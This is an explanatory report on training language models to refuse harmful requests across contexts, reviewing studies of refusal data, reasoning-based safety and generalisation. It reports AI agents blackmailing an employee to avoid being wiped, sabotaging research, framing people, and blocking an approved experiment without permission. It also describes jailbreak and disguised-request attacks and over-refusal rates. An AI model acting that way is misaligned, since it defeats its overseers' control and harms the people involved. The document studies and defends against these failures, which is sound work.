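| Context | Share of harmful requests | Rise in failure rate | Extra failures per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in English | 40% | 2 points | 8 |
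| More than 20 turns | 10% | 15 points | 15 |
| With memories | 60% | 10 points | 60 |

This developer would test memories first if all failures were equally serious. But if the failures in long conversations mostly concerned suicide and the developer gave them ten times the weight, they would count as 150, and the developer would test long conversations first.

Before a pilot, published results can suggest what to test first. A developer using a small open model in Swahili or Bengali should probably start with language, while one using a leading closed model has more reason to start with long conversations or memory. Long conversations and memory are both urgent for a companion app because its users may talk to it for months and confide in it. A customer service bot that answers in English and stores nothing about each user after a few messages may need little testing in any of the three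 areas.

These contexts also occur together. A model that does well separately in Swahili, in long conversations and with remembered personal details may still fail when a Swahili speaker returns to a conversation for the fortieth time. After testing the most important context, the developer should test it in combination with the contexts that most often accompany it among its users.

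## Adding the missing contexts to the training data

Retraining a model with added examples from a missing context can fix a failure, and it is also the best test of whether the coverage gap caused the failure.

### Choosing gaps and finding requests

The developer first ranks the gaps by frequency, severity and measured failure rate. Adding a missing context can wait if the model already refuses harmful requests in that context.

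Spreading the budget over several gaps is usually better, because the first few hundred examples for each gap tend to help most. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus varying numbers of safety examples. They scored answers to harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 0.95 with 250 random ones, and 0.64 with 500. If two equally serious gaps responded like this, 250 examples for each would help more than 500 for one.

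The easiest source of new requests is the existing dataset. A developer with a thousand chat questions about fraud could have a model rewrite them as tasks for an agent with access to email and invoices. This also produces matched pairs of chat questions and agent tasks. But the rewritten requests keep the ideas of the originals, and *WildTeaming at Scale* acknowledges that its model-written prompts do not fully resemble real users' prompts in form or content. Real requests from the developer's own traffic are worth adding where privacy rules allow, even if there are only a few dozen.

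Prompts written by models also have recurring flaws that the developer needs to correct. The WildJailbreak researchers removed some of the prompts that began with overused openings such as "Imagine" and "You are a". *Safety for Whom?*, which trains a model to refuse political manipulation but answer ordinary political questions, set a target length for each prompt because the generator otherwise wrote too many short ones. It also rejected any prompt too similar to an earlier one on the same point and tried up to three times to replace it.

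The developer then removes near-duplicates from the training set and keeps reworded training prompts out of the test set. *Safety for Whom?* stored its training and test prompts separately but had not finished checking for near-duplicates between them.

### Writing the answers

Safety data with poor answers can be useless or even make a model less safe. The WildJailbreak paper trained one model on older public safety data, including HH-RLHF. That model failed on 66% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, compared with 59% for a model trained without any safety data. The paper attributes this to the older sets recording which of two answers people preferred, since the better of two answers can still be bad. It also removed every refusal from its general training data because some answers began by refusing and then complied.

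In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) isolated the effect of the responses by changing only those in a set of 256 safety examples. Some versions began with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and others gave only the reasons. Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 6% of explicit harmful requests in every version. On four harder tests, including WildJailbreak, its average failure rate was 25% after training on stock refusals alone and 20% after training on reasons alone. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 27% and 15%.

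Giving reasons for refusing also reduced over-refusal, particularly when the reasons named the act. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "this kind of behaviour is illegal". One likely cause is that a stock refusal fits every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word.

The answer also has to suit the context. If software reads the model's output, a written apology may cause an error. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, worked with models that mark a point or box on an image for a robot or program to act on. They trained one version to refuse in plain text and another to refuse in the usual output format, with placeholder coordinates that lead to no action.

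#### Refusing after an answer has begun

Most refusals in safety data come in the first few words of the answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) call this refusal position bias in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, and they found the same pattern in trained models. Across 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 441 times and later only twice.

The training data lacks half-written harmful answers, so it shows the model how to refuse at the start but never how to stop partway through. This gap matters when the harm becomes clear only after the model has begun to answer, as when it completes a program whose harmful purpose emerges as the code grows.

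Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, used 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, each with a safe and a harmful answer, alongside 60,000 ordinary examples. It has two parts. In the first, the model sees the beginning of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and learns to continue with the safe answer. In the second, it learns to produce the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. For one request, the quantity that training minimises is:

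loss = −log P(safe answer | request, first *k* tokens of harmful answer) − sum over *t* of log P("sorry" | request, harmful answer before token *t*)

A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives the model 200 chances to learn to stop, compared with one from the first part alone. Neither part rewards the model for writing the harmful text.

These are the failure rates for Llama-3-70B:

| Training | Code-completion attack | Average of four attacks that only send prompts | Average of two attacks that need access to the model |
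|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86% | 64% | 85% |
| Safe answer after part of a harmful one | 88% | 56% | 31% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28% | 18% | 9% |
| Both | 22% | 12% | 3% |

Ordinary preference training on the same safe and harmful answers did not reduce failures on the code-completion attack, so showing the model harmful answers was not enough. Teaching the model to refuse at every position seems to be what reduced them.

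General caution, which would also lower failure rates, explains little of the improvement. Over-refusal did rise from 19% to 64%, but it fell to 18% when Yuan, Jiao and colleagues added 200 harmless prompts that look harmful. The average failure rate over all six attacks was then 13%, compared with 71% for ordinary refusals. The 18% figure somewhat understates over-refusal, because the 200 added prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

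### Harmful prompts that the pipeline drops

A developer who adds missing contexts to the training data can create a new gap by filtering out prompts. If a pipeline keeps a harmful prompt only when the model produces a refusal that a classifier accepts, the dropped prompts are likely to be the ones on which the model most needs training.

For example, suppose a developer collects 900 explicit and 100 disguised requests. If the pipeline drops 5% of the explicit requests and 60% of the disguised ones, 855 explicit and 40 disguised requests remain. The disguised share falls from 10% to 4.5%, and an audit of the collected prompts would not show this drop.

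In *Safety for Whom?*, one attempt per prompt left 8,009 of 40,293 prompts, or 19.88%, without an accepted refusal. The researchers' first version of the dataset kept no record of the prompts it dropped. They tried three remedies:

| Remedy | What happens to a prompt without an accepted refusal |
|---|---|
| Graft | It gets a general refusal that the classifier accepted for another prompt |
| Escalate | The model tries again, in up to four stages, with stronger instructions to refuse |
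| Escalate and Graft | The model tries again, and any prompt that still fails gets a general refusal |

Escalate left only 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without a refusal. Graft takes fewer resources and can fill every gap, but its answers aren't specific to the request, which Kim and Kim's results suggest is a disadvantage. The combined method used each general refusal at most five times.

Training Qwen3-8B on the Escalate data raised its refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general tests of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though the training covered only politics. However, the model also refused 74% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 2%. Much of the drop in unsafe answers on the general tests may therefore come from indiscriminate refusal.

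The results do not show which remedy is best. With the same harmless conversations added, Qwen3-8B refused 84% of harmful political requests after training on the Escalate data and 80% with Graft. A second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refused 54% with Escalate and 79% with Graft. *Safety for Whom?* does not rank the remedies or claim that recovering the dropped prompts made the model safer than leaving them out. To test whether recovering them helps, the researchers could set aside some of the 8,009 recovered prompts, train one model on the rest and another on the same number of easier prompts, and compare how often each fails on the prompts set aside.

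### Choosing the mix and retraining

Early work suggested that a small amount of safety data could make a model much safer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe answers, and added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, as little as about 3% of the training data, greatly reduced the harm. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions.

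The requests in those tests were explicit. Adversarially worded requests seem to need much more data. In the WildJailbreak experiments, 2,000 safety items helped, but raising a combined score for safety and answering harmless requests above 95% took up to 60,000 safety items, about 29% of a training mix that also included 150,000 ordinary items.

The right percentage of new safety data depends on the model and the context. A developer can keep the ordinary data fixed, try increasing amounts of new safety data, and stop when failures in the target context level off or over-refusal starts to rise.

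#### Which examples help most

With a small budget, the choice of examples matters. Pham and colleagues drew their safety examples from the dataset that Bianchi and colleagues had built, which also contains harmless instructions and safe answers that are not refusals. They measured failure rates on attack prompts:

| How they chose the examples | 150 examples | 250 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
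| At random | 27.4% | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Evenly across harm categories | 23.4% | 13.3% | 6.4% |
| Evenly, using only refusals of harmful instructions | 20.4% | 11.9% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, careful selection cut failures by a quarter, but adding 100 more random examples cut them by nearly half. By 1,000 examples, the methods differed by less than a point. The categories are topics such as violence and fraud, so the experiment does not show that spreading examples across contexts helps. However, a developer could easily use the same procedure with contexts.

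#### When to add the examples

The new examples may lose some of their effect if other training follows, as happened when Hahm and colleagues trained models on harmless agent tasks. But *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in experiments on four models, 84% of the gain from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. If safety training had cut a failure rate from 40% to 15%, keeping 84% of that gain would leave the rate at 19%.

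The two results are not directly comparable, because the second study mainly covered harm that agents cause without a malicious request. The safest course is to measure failures in the target context again after the last stage of training.

### Training with and without each part of WildJailbreak

To test coverage, the WildJailbreak researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak set included 50,000 examples each of plain harmful, plain benign, adversarial harmful and adversarial benign requests. The researchers then trained other copies of the model without some of these types. The table shows the failure rates.

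| Safety data | Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | Adversarial requests (WildJailbreak's own test) | Jailbreak templates written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Both adversarial parts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% |

The copy trained only on plain requests failed on 57.5% of adversarial requests, while the copy trained only on adversarial requests failed on 2.5% of them. The amount of safety data does not explain this difference, because each copy got two of the four equal parts, apparently 100,000 items. Training on plain requests did not protect the model against adversarial ones. Training on adversarial requests gave only partial protection against plain ones, since that copy failed on 20.8% of them.

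The 55-point difference probably overstates the benefit in real use, because the researchers made the adversarial test prompts with the same method and list of tactics as the training data, although the harmful requests were different. On the jailbreak templates, which came from another source, the difference was 28 points. On a third set, of simple templated jailbreaks, both copies refused about 80% of the prompts.

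The copy trained only on harmful requests had the lowest failure rate on WildJailbreak's own test, but it refused 54% of harmless requests with adversarial wording. It also did much worse on the human-written templates than the copy trained on all four parts did. The harmless examples may have helped the model recognise harm in unfamiliar wording, though the full mix also contained twice as much WildJailbreak data.

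### Separating context from the amount of data

Suppose a developer adds a thousand refusals involving tools, and the model then fails less often with tools. The cause could be the tools in the examples or just the thousand extra refusals. To find out which, the developer trains another copy of the model on a thousand extra chat refusals instead. The figures below are invented.

| Training | Failure rate with tools | Fall |
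|---|---|---|
| Original data | 40% | |
| 1,000 chat refusals added | 35% | 5 points |
| 1,000 tool refusals added | 15% | 25 points |

Adding safety data of any kind accounts for 5 points of the improvement, and covering the missing context accounts for the other 20. Without the second copy, the developer would have credited all 25 points to coverage.

The two sets of examples should concern the same harms and give equally good reasons for refusing. Records of agents' work are often much longer than chats, so the developer should also keep the amount of training similar for both sets. The test should use tools that appear in neither set. With 200 test requests, the 20-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. Chance differences between training runs add further uncertainty. In *Safety for Whom?*, changing only the random seed altered refusal rates on political requests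 by up to four points, so each copy needs more than one training run.

Bianchi and colleagues ran an early version of this control. They trained models on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") or as an equal mix. The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than the other two did. The training sets covered the same harms, so even a change in grammatical form limited how well refusals carried over.

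Shayegani and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked models for the same harmful help in two ways, as a question to answer in words and as a request to mark the relevant place in an image. Each of the five models refused the marking requests less often, for all three kinds of harm. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with different safety data and measured how often it refused harmful requests, including robot safety requests, which none of the training data covered.

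| Form of the safety data | Direct harm, question | Direct harm, marking | Robot safety, question | Robot safety, marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 78% | 10% | 46% | 5% |
| Questions only | 87% | 2% | 63% | 3% |
| Marking only | 96% | 94% | 85% | 71% |
| Both | 93% | 97% | 80% | 69% |

Refusals learned from marking carried over well to questions, but refusals learned from questions did not carry over to marking at all. Questions made up only one in six refusals in the full mix, so the model that learned refusals only from questions probably saw far fewer of them than the model that learned from marking. That could explain a smaller improvement, but not why the model did worse on marking than the original. The ordinary marking examples in the mix may have caused this by teaching the model to return a location whenever someone asked for one.

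Part of the gain from marking data was general caution, since the model trained only on marking data refused 55% of the harmless prompts in a separate test, up from 15%. The model trained on both forms of data refused only 25% of those prompts, yet it refused harmful marking requests about as often as the model trained only on marking data, so caution is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

Nawal and colleagues got a different result with tools, where written refusals carried over to tool calls in at least three small models. So a developer can't tell in advance whether a new context needs its own examples, and has to run the control with the model and context in question.

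## Teaching reasons instead of covering every context

A control like this can show whether one context needs its own examples, but no developer can run it for every context. In an earlier example, a few features of a request produced 360 combinations, and each new tool or product adds more. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) accept that Anthropic cannot list and train on every scenario in which Claude might act badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI make a similar point about the growing range of uses.

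One response is to keep adding contexts to the training data, starting with the most common and most dangerous, and accept that some will always be missing. Another is to teach something that applies in any context, such as the reasons for refusing, a habit of checking requests against written rules, or a standard for what a safe answer may contain. If this worked, it would need much less data, because a few thousand examples could protect a model in contexts that nobody had thought of. Researchers disagree about how far such training carries over to new contexts.

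### Why Claude 4 agents misbehaved

Anthropic's evidence comes from fictional scenarios where a model acting as an agent can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something plainly wrong. In the best-known scenario, an employee is about to wipe the agent, which can blackmail him because it has read in company emails that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time.

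Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. The rewards in safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chat.

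They think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI characters in fiction often do. This fits well with a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if its safety training were partly tied to the name Claude.

The rest of the evidence for the diagnosis is mostly indirect. Further reinforcement learning reduced misconduct, so harmful rewards are an unlikely cause. Better safety data reduced it much more, but a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. The most efficient remedy was more chat data without tools, so the missing tools can't have been the whole problem. The old chat data must also have lacked something that better chat data could supply.

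### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Before any new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on scenarios very similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

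They then improved the answers but kept the same kind of scenario. When generating the answers, they used a system prompt to tell the model to think carefully about its role, act openly and respect rules, and they deleted this prompt before training. In the new answers, the model more often explained why the tempting action would be wrong. Training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3%.

In a third dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval.

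| Added training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the answers | Not stated | 19% |

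The last row is the best evidence that the quality of the answers matters. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave) and rewrote the answer to fit that part. Without this step, the advice data barely helped, so moving the dilemma from the AI to the user did little by itself.

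It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. The added system prompts also included instructions to defer to people and avoid deception, and the rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would keep each decision and delete only the reasons for it. Kim and Kim's experiment with refusals came close to this, and giving reasons outperformed stock refusals by only 5 to 12 points.

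Models trained on scenarios close to the test also did worse outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on near-test scenarios on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

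### Stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations a model brings from pretraining. They trained models on synthetic blog posts, papers and other documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail, yet a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. The result therefore doesn't show whether the advantage would survive the training on ordinary agent tasks that weakened refusals in other models.

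The experiment closest to adding a missing context started with ordinary chat requests for harmful help. The researchers left the users' messages unchanged but added tool definitions, which were never useful, and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request look acceptable. Mixing these conversations into the training data made the model improve somewhat faster on the misconduct tests. *Teaching Claude Why* describes this effect as substantial in its introduction but as small, though significant, in its results section, which seems the safer description. Because the researchers added the tools and system prompts together, it is unclear which helped.

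Superficially adding a context therefore gave a small gain, while improving the answers gave a large one. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the gains from the different methods add up, so a developer can combine them.

### From misconduct to harmful requests

All these tests measure the model's own misconduct, such as blackmail that no user requested, whereas contextual coverage concerns users who ask for harmful help. The difference matters most when users disguise their requests. In the blackmail test, the model has all the facts that make the act wrong, and training on reasons may lead it to act on them. A user who disguises a request hides such facts, so a model that can fully explain why stealing a stop sign is dangerous may still tell someone who claims to be a county worker how to cut through the post.

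Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence closer to the question. Their model trained across many domains also did better on AgentHarm, which tests how agents respond to harmful requests.

Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They also acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of failures and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Their experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

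Later tests support the caution about coverage. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then searched for situations that would produce new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that its managers approved. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5, though both told the team what they had done. These rates are not typical, because the researchers were looking for failures, but they show that a perfect score in one kind of dilemma need not extend to another.

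There is also direct evidence against the value of reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open model gpt-oss-20b the same five rules in three versions. One version gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived most of the rules from American interests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward these models and the original for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The reasons behind the rules made little difference. After 60 steps, the rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this form rose from 8% to 82% in the original model, and to 60% in the models that had learned the rules. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

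The models that had learned the rules also became good at finding exceptions to them. Of their harmful answers, 92% came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

This experiment was a harsh test, since the later training directly rewarded harm. The reason it gave for avoiding harm was also strange: America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Explaining who would be hurt might have worked better. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them.

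### Reasoning about safety before answering

In most safety training, developers use written rules to choose or label examples, and the model has to infer the rules from those examples. Deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1, teaches the model the text of the rules. The developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They put the relevant rules in the system prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers, and filter out the bad ones. They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the rules.

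A rule against helping people evade the police applies whether a request is in English, Swahili or a cipher, while a set of training examples may include only requests in English. OpenAI reports that o1, which learned such rules in training, was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts, and that this training generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the rules.

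*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a version of deliberative alignment in which a weaker model learns from the reasoning of a stronger reasoning model. It attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model. This resembles Anthropic's explanation that a model falls back on its pretraining.

#### A controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning more carefully with a method they call TARS. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,600 examples of another model's reasoning about harmful prompts. They kept this stage short so the model would still try varied approaches, and they did not require every example to be safe. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful.

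For harmful prompts, the reward depended on the highest harm score that OpenAI's Moderation API gave the answer in any category:

safety reward = 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, otherwise 1 − highest score

An answer that scored 0.3 for violence would therefore get a reward of 0.7. A separate reward model scored answers to harmless prompts on how well they completed the task. When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the reasoning became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

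Kim and colleagues compared TARS with preference training, reinforcement learning without reasoning, and imitation of more reasoning examples, using the same prompts and the same amount of computing. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. It did better than the same reinforcement learning without reasoning, so the reasoning itself must have helped. But reinforcement learning without reasoning also beat imitation with reasoning. They found that imitation tended to overfit to the training prompts, which suggests that what the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over better to new prompts.

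In an attack called PAIR, another model keeps rewriting a harmful request. When the reasoning stayed in its proper format, the TARS model resisted 94% of these attacks, compared with 73% for the model that had imitated examples. The TARS model also reasoned longer about less clear-cut topics. It used an average of 457 tokens on requests for potentially unqualified advice and 290 on requests for hate speech.

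All the tests used single messages, so they don't cover tool use or long conversations. The Moderation API misses many harmful answers, so TARS may have rewarded some of them during training, although a different classifier judged the final tests.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) takes the idea further by training models to reason about principles they don't see until they are in use. Its models won between 66.8% and 86.9% of comparisons with models only prompted to reflect on the principles, and kept an advantage in domains unlike those in training. A developer with such a model could write a rule for a new context instead of collecting examples. But a win means only that one answer followed the principles better than another, so the win rates don't measure how often the models would give harmful help.

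### Judging the answer instead of the request

The version of deliberative alignment that OpenAI used for o1 and o3 still trained the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and a well-disguised harmful request can get it to comply. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, puts more weight on what the answer contains. Under the revised policy on illicit behaviour, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance by giving or troubleshooting a detailed procedure, but a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. The model still refuses when a user states a clear intention to cause harm. For other requests, the user's story matters less, so the training data doesn't need an example of every story.

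Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, and differed only in the safety method. On prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, the version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. When its answers to malicious requests were safe, they scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

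Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers about illicit behaviour as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found it more helpful than that version in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed the same tendency.

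Judging the answer shifts part of the coverage problem from the model to the grader, which has to recognise dangerous detail in every language and format. Because the reward depends only on the prompt and the final response, it would not discourage agents from making forbidden tool calls and then refusing in their last message, a pattern Cartagena and Teixeira found. It also might not penalise harmless-looking answers that a user combines into a dangerous plan.

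### An argument that safety carries over less well

Reasons, rules and standards for answers all depend on the model applying what it has learned to tasks it hasn't seen. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this may be inherently harder for safe behaviour than for getting a task done. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the right behaviour can change when the task changes a little:

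Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(a) − f(b)| / |a − b| for any two tasks *a* and *b*

Suppose a model has learned the right action for task 0 and task 1, and now faces task 0.5. If the constant is 2, the right action is within 1 of each known action, so a guess between them will be fairly good. If the constant is 100, the right action could be 50 away from both, so the known actions are a poor guide.

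Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple control problem. At each step, a system's state depends on its previous state, the agent's action and an outside disturbance. The task specifies how heavily to penalise different departures from the target state. For each task, control theory gives a best rule for choosing actions when disturbances are random, and another for the worst possible disturbances. They call the first rule unsafe and the second safe, and prove that under certain conditions:

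Lip(safe) ≥ *c* × Lip(unsafe), where *c* = α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

Here ‖A‖ is how strongly the state carries over from one step to the next, ‖B‖ is how strongly actions affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when the penalty on actions is smaller. The factor α is at most 1 and depends on whether these effects are strongest in the same direction.

In a one-dimensional system where ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α all equal 1, *c* is 1 / (6‖A‖). If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe rule is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. If ‖A‖ is 0.2, *c* is 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is more sensitive. In the researchers' simulations, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive even when the conditions of the proof did not hold.

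#### The test with a language model

Slutzky and colleagues then looked for the same effect in an agent that enters customer records through a web browser. GPT-5.2, the teacher, completed 30 kinds of task, such as creating an account. In one version it also followed seven safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information and asking about phone numbers of the wrong length. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the teacher on 24 of the tasks, without giving it the rules, and tested it on the other six. The table shows how often the Llama model's actions differed from the teacher's.

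| Teacher | New examples of the 24 training tasks | Six unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the safety rules | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Followed the safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The student copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour carried over much less well to new ones. This pattern held on average over eight repetitions, so it was not just random variation.

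However, the error rate is an imperfect measure of safety. An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly, so a suitable warning in different words was an error. The safe teacher wrote more warnings, which may have exaggerated the gap on unfamiliar tasks. It also followed more rules, so a useful control would be a teacher that followed seven arbitrary rules, such as filling in the job title before the first name. If the student had as much trouble with those, the difficulty would come from unstated rules in general, not from safety.

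The proof is narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. It covers linear systems and one kind of safety, coping with disturbances, and it relies on other research to connect the Lipschitz constant with the difficulty of learning. It doesn't cover refusals. Refusing an openly harmful request may even be simpler than fulfilling it, because nearly the same refusal works for thousands of requests. The argument applies better to ambiguous requests and to agents that must do part of a task and leave out the rest, where a small change in the request can change what is safe.

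### Safety that did carry over

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found that safe behaviour can transfer to new tasks. The experiments used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B in simulated workplaces where breaking a stated rule earned more than any permitted strategy. For example, an agent could finish more work by making more requests to an outside service than it was allowed. One copy of the model got a reward for the work alone. Another also lost a point if it broke any rule along the way:

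reward = task reward − 1 if the agent broke a rule at any step

Shen trained both copies on tasks about limited resources, then tested them on tasks about releasing finished work, where the requirements for evidence and approval could change partway through. Both copies completed all the work on 32 unseen tasks, but the copy trained with the penalty did so without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other copy.

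Some of the 36-point gap on the release tasks may arise because training without the penalty made the model worse. Shen also reports results for the original model on new resource tasks, where it finished safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone cut this to 25.0%, while training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. Training with the penalty therefore improved on the original model there, but it is unclear how much of the gap on the release tasks reflects a similar improvement.

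Transfer was weaker in other tests. When the release tasks also involved changing permissions to use outside vendors, the advantage was 10.9 points. Shen also trained models on checking software repairs and tested them on allocating resources, where the penalty reduced profitable rule-breaking from 45.2% to 27.4% of attempts.

These results do not contradict those of Slutzky and colleagues, because the two experiments taught safety differently.

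| | Slutzky and colleagues | Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
| Training | Imitating a safe teacher | Trying actions and losing reward for violations |
| Were the rules in the model's instructions? | No | Yes |
| Result on new tasks | Much worse imitation of the safe teacher than of the unsafe one | Far fewer violations on some tasks, moderately fewer on others |

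Slutzky and colleagues' student had to work out seven rules from examples, whereas a model that can read a rule only has to apply it. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on demonstrations than against teaching rules or reasons. Kutasov and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since 10,000 demonstrations of good behaviour in near-test scenarios achieved so little. But Shen's agents faced limits on how they could work, not users who wanted help with harm, so researchers also need to test whether the agents' success extends to harmful requests.

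A direct test would compare teaching reasons with covering more contexts on the same budget. A developer could train four copies of a model to refuse the same harmful requests, one for each combination of setting (chat or tool use) and response (a stock refusal or a refusal with reasons). The developer would then measure failures with unfamiliar tools and in a context that none of the copies had seen, such as long conversations. If the chat examples with reasons reduced failures in both tests about as much as the tool examples did, the developer could spend less on collecting new contexts. If only the tool examples reduced failures with tools, each important context would still need its own examples.

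## Checking that a fix works and does not block harmless requests

Whether a developer adds missing contexts or teaches reasons, the retrained model may still give harmful help in contexts that the new data did not include, or it may refuse harmless requests that it used to answer. A low failure rate on requests like the new training examples would not rule out either problem.

### Keeping whole contexts out of training

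Suppose a developer has a model write ten versions of each of 100 harmful requests involving tools, and pairs every version with a refusal. If a random fifth of these examples are held out for testing, almost every test request will have a reworded copy in the training data. With three versions of each request, about 96% of test requests still would (1 − 0.2²). If the retrained model refuses 95% of requests that have such a copy but only 60% of new ones, the test will show a failure rate of about 5%, while the rate on new requests is 40%.

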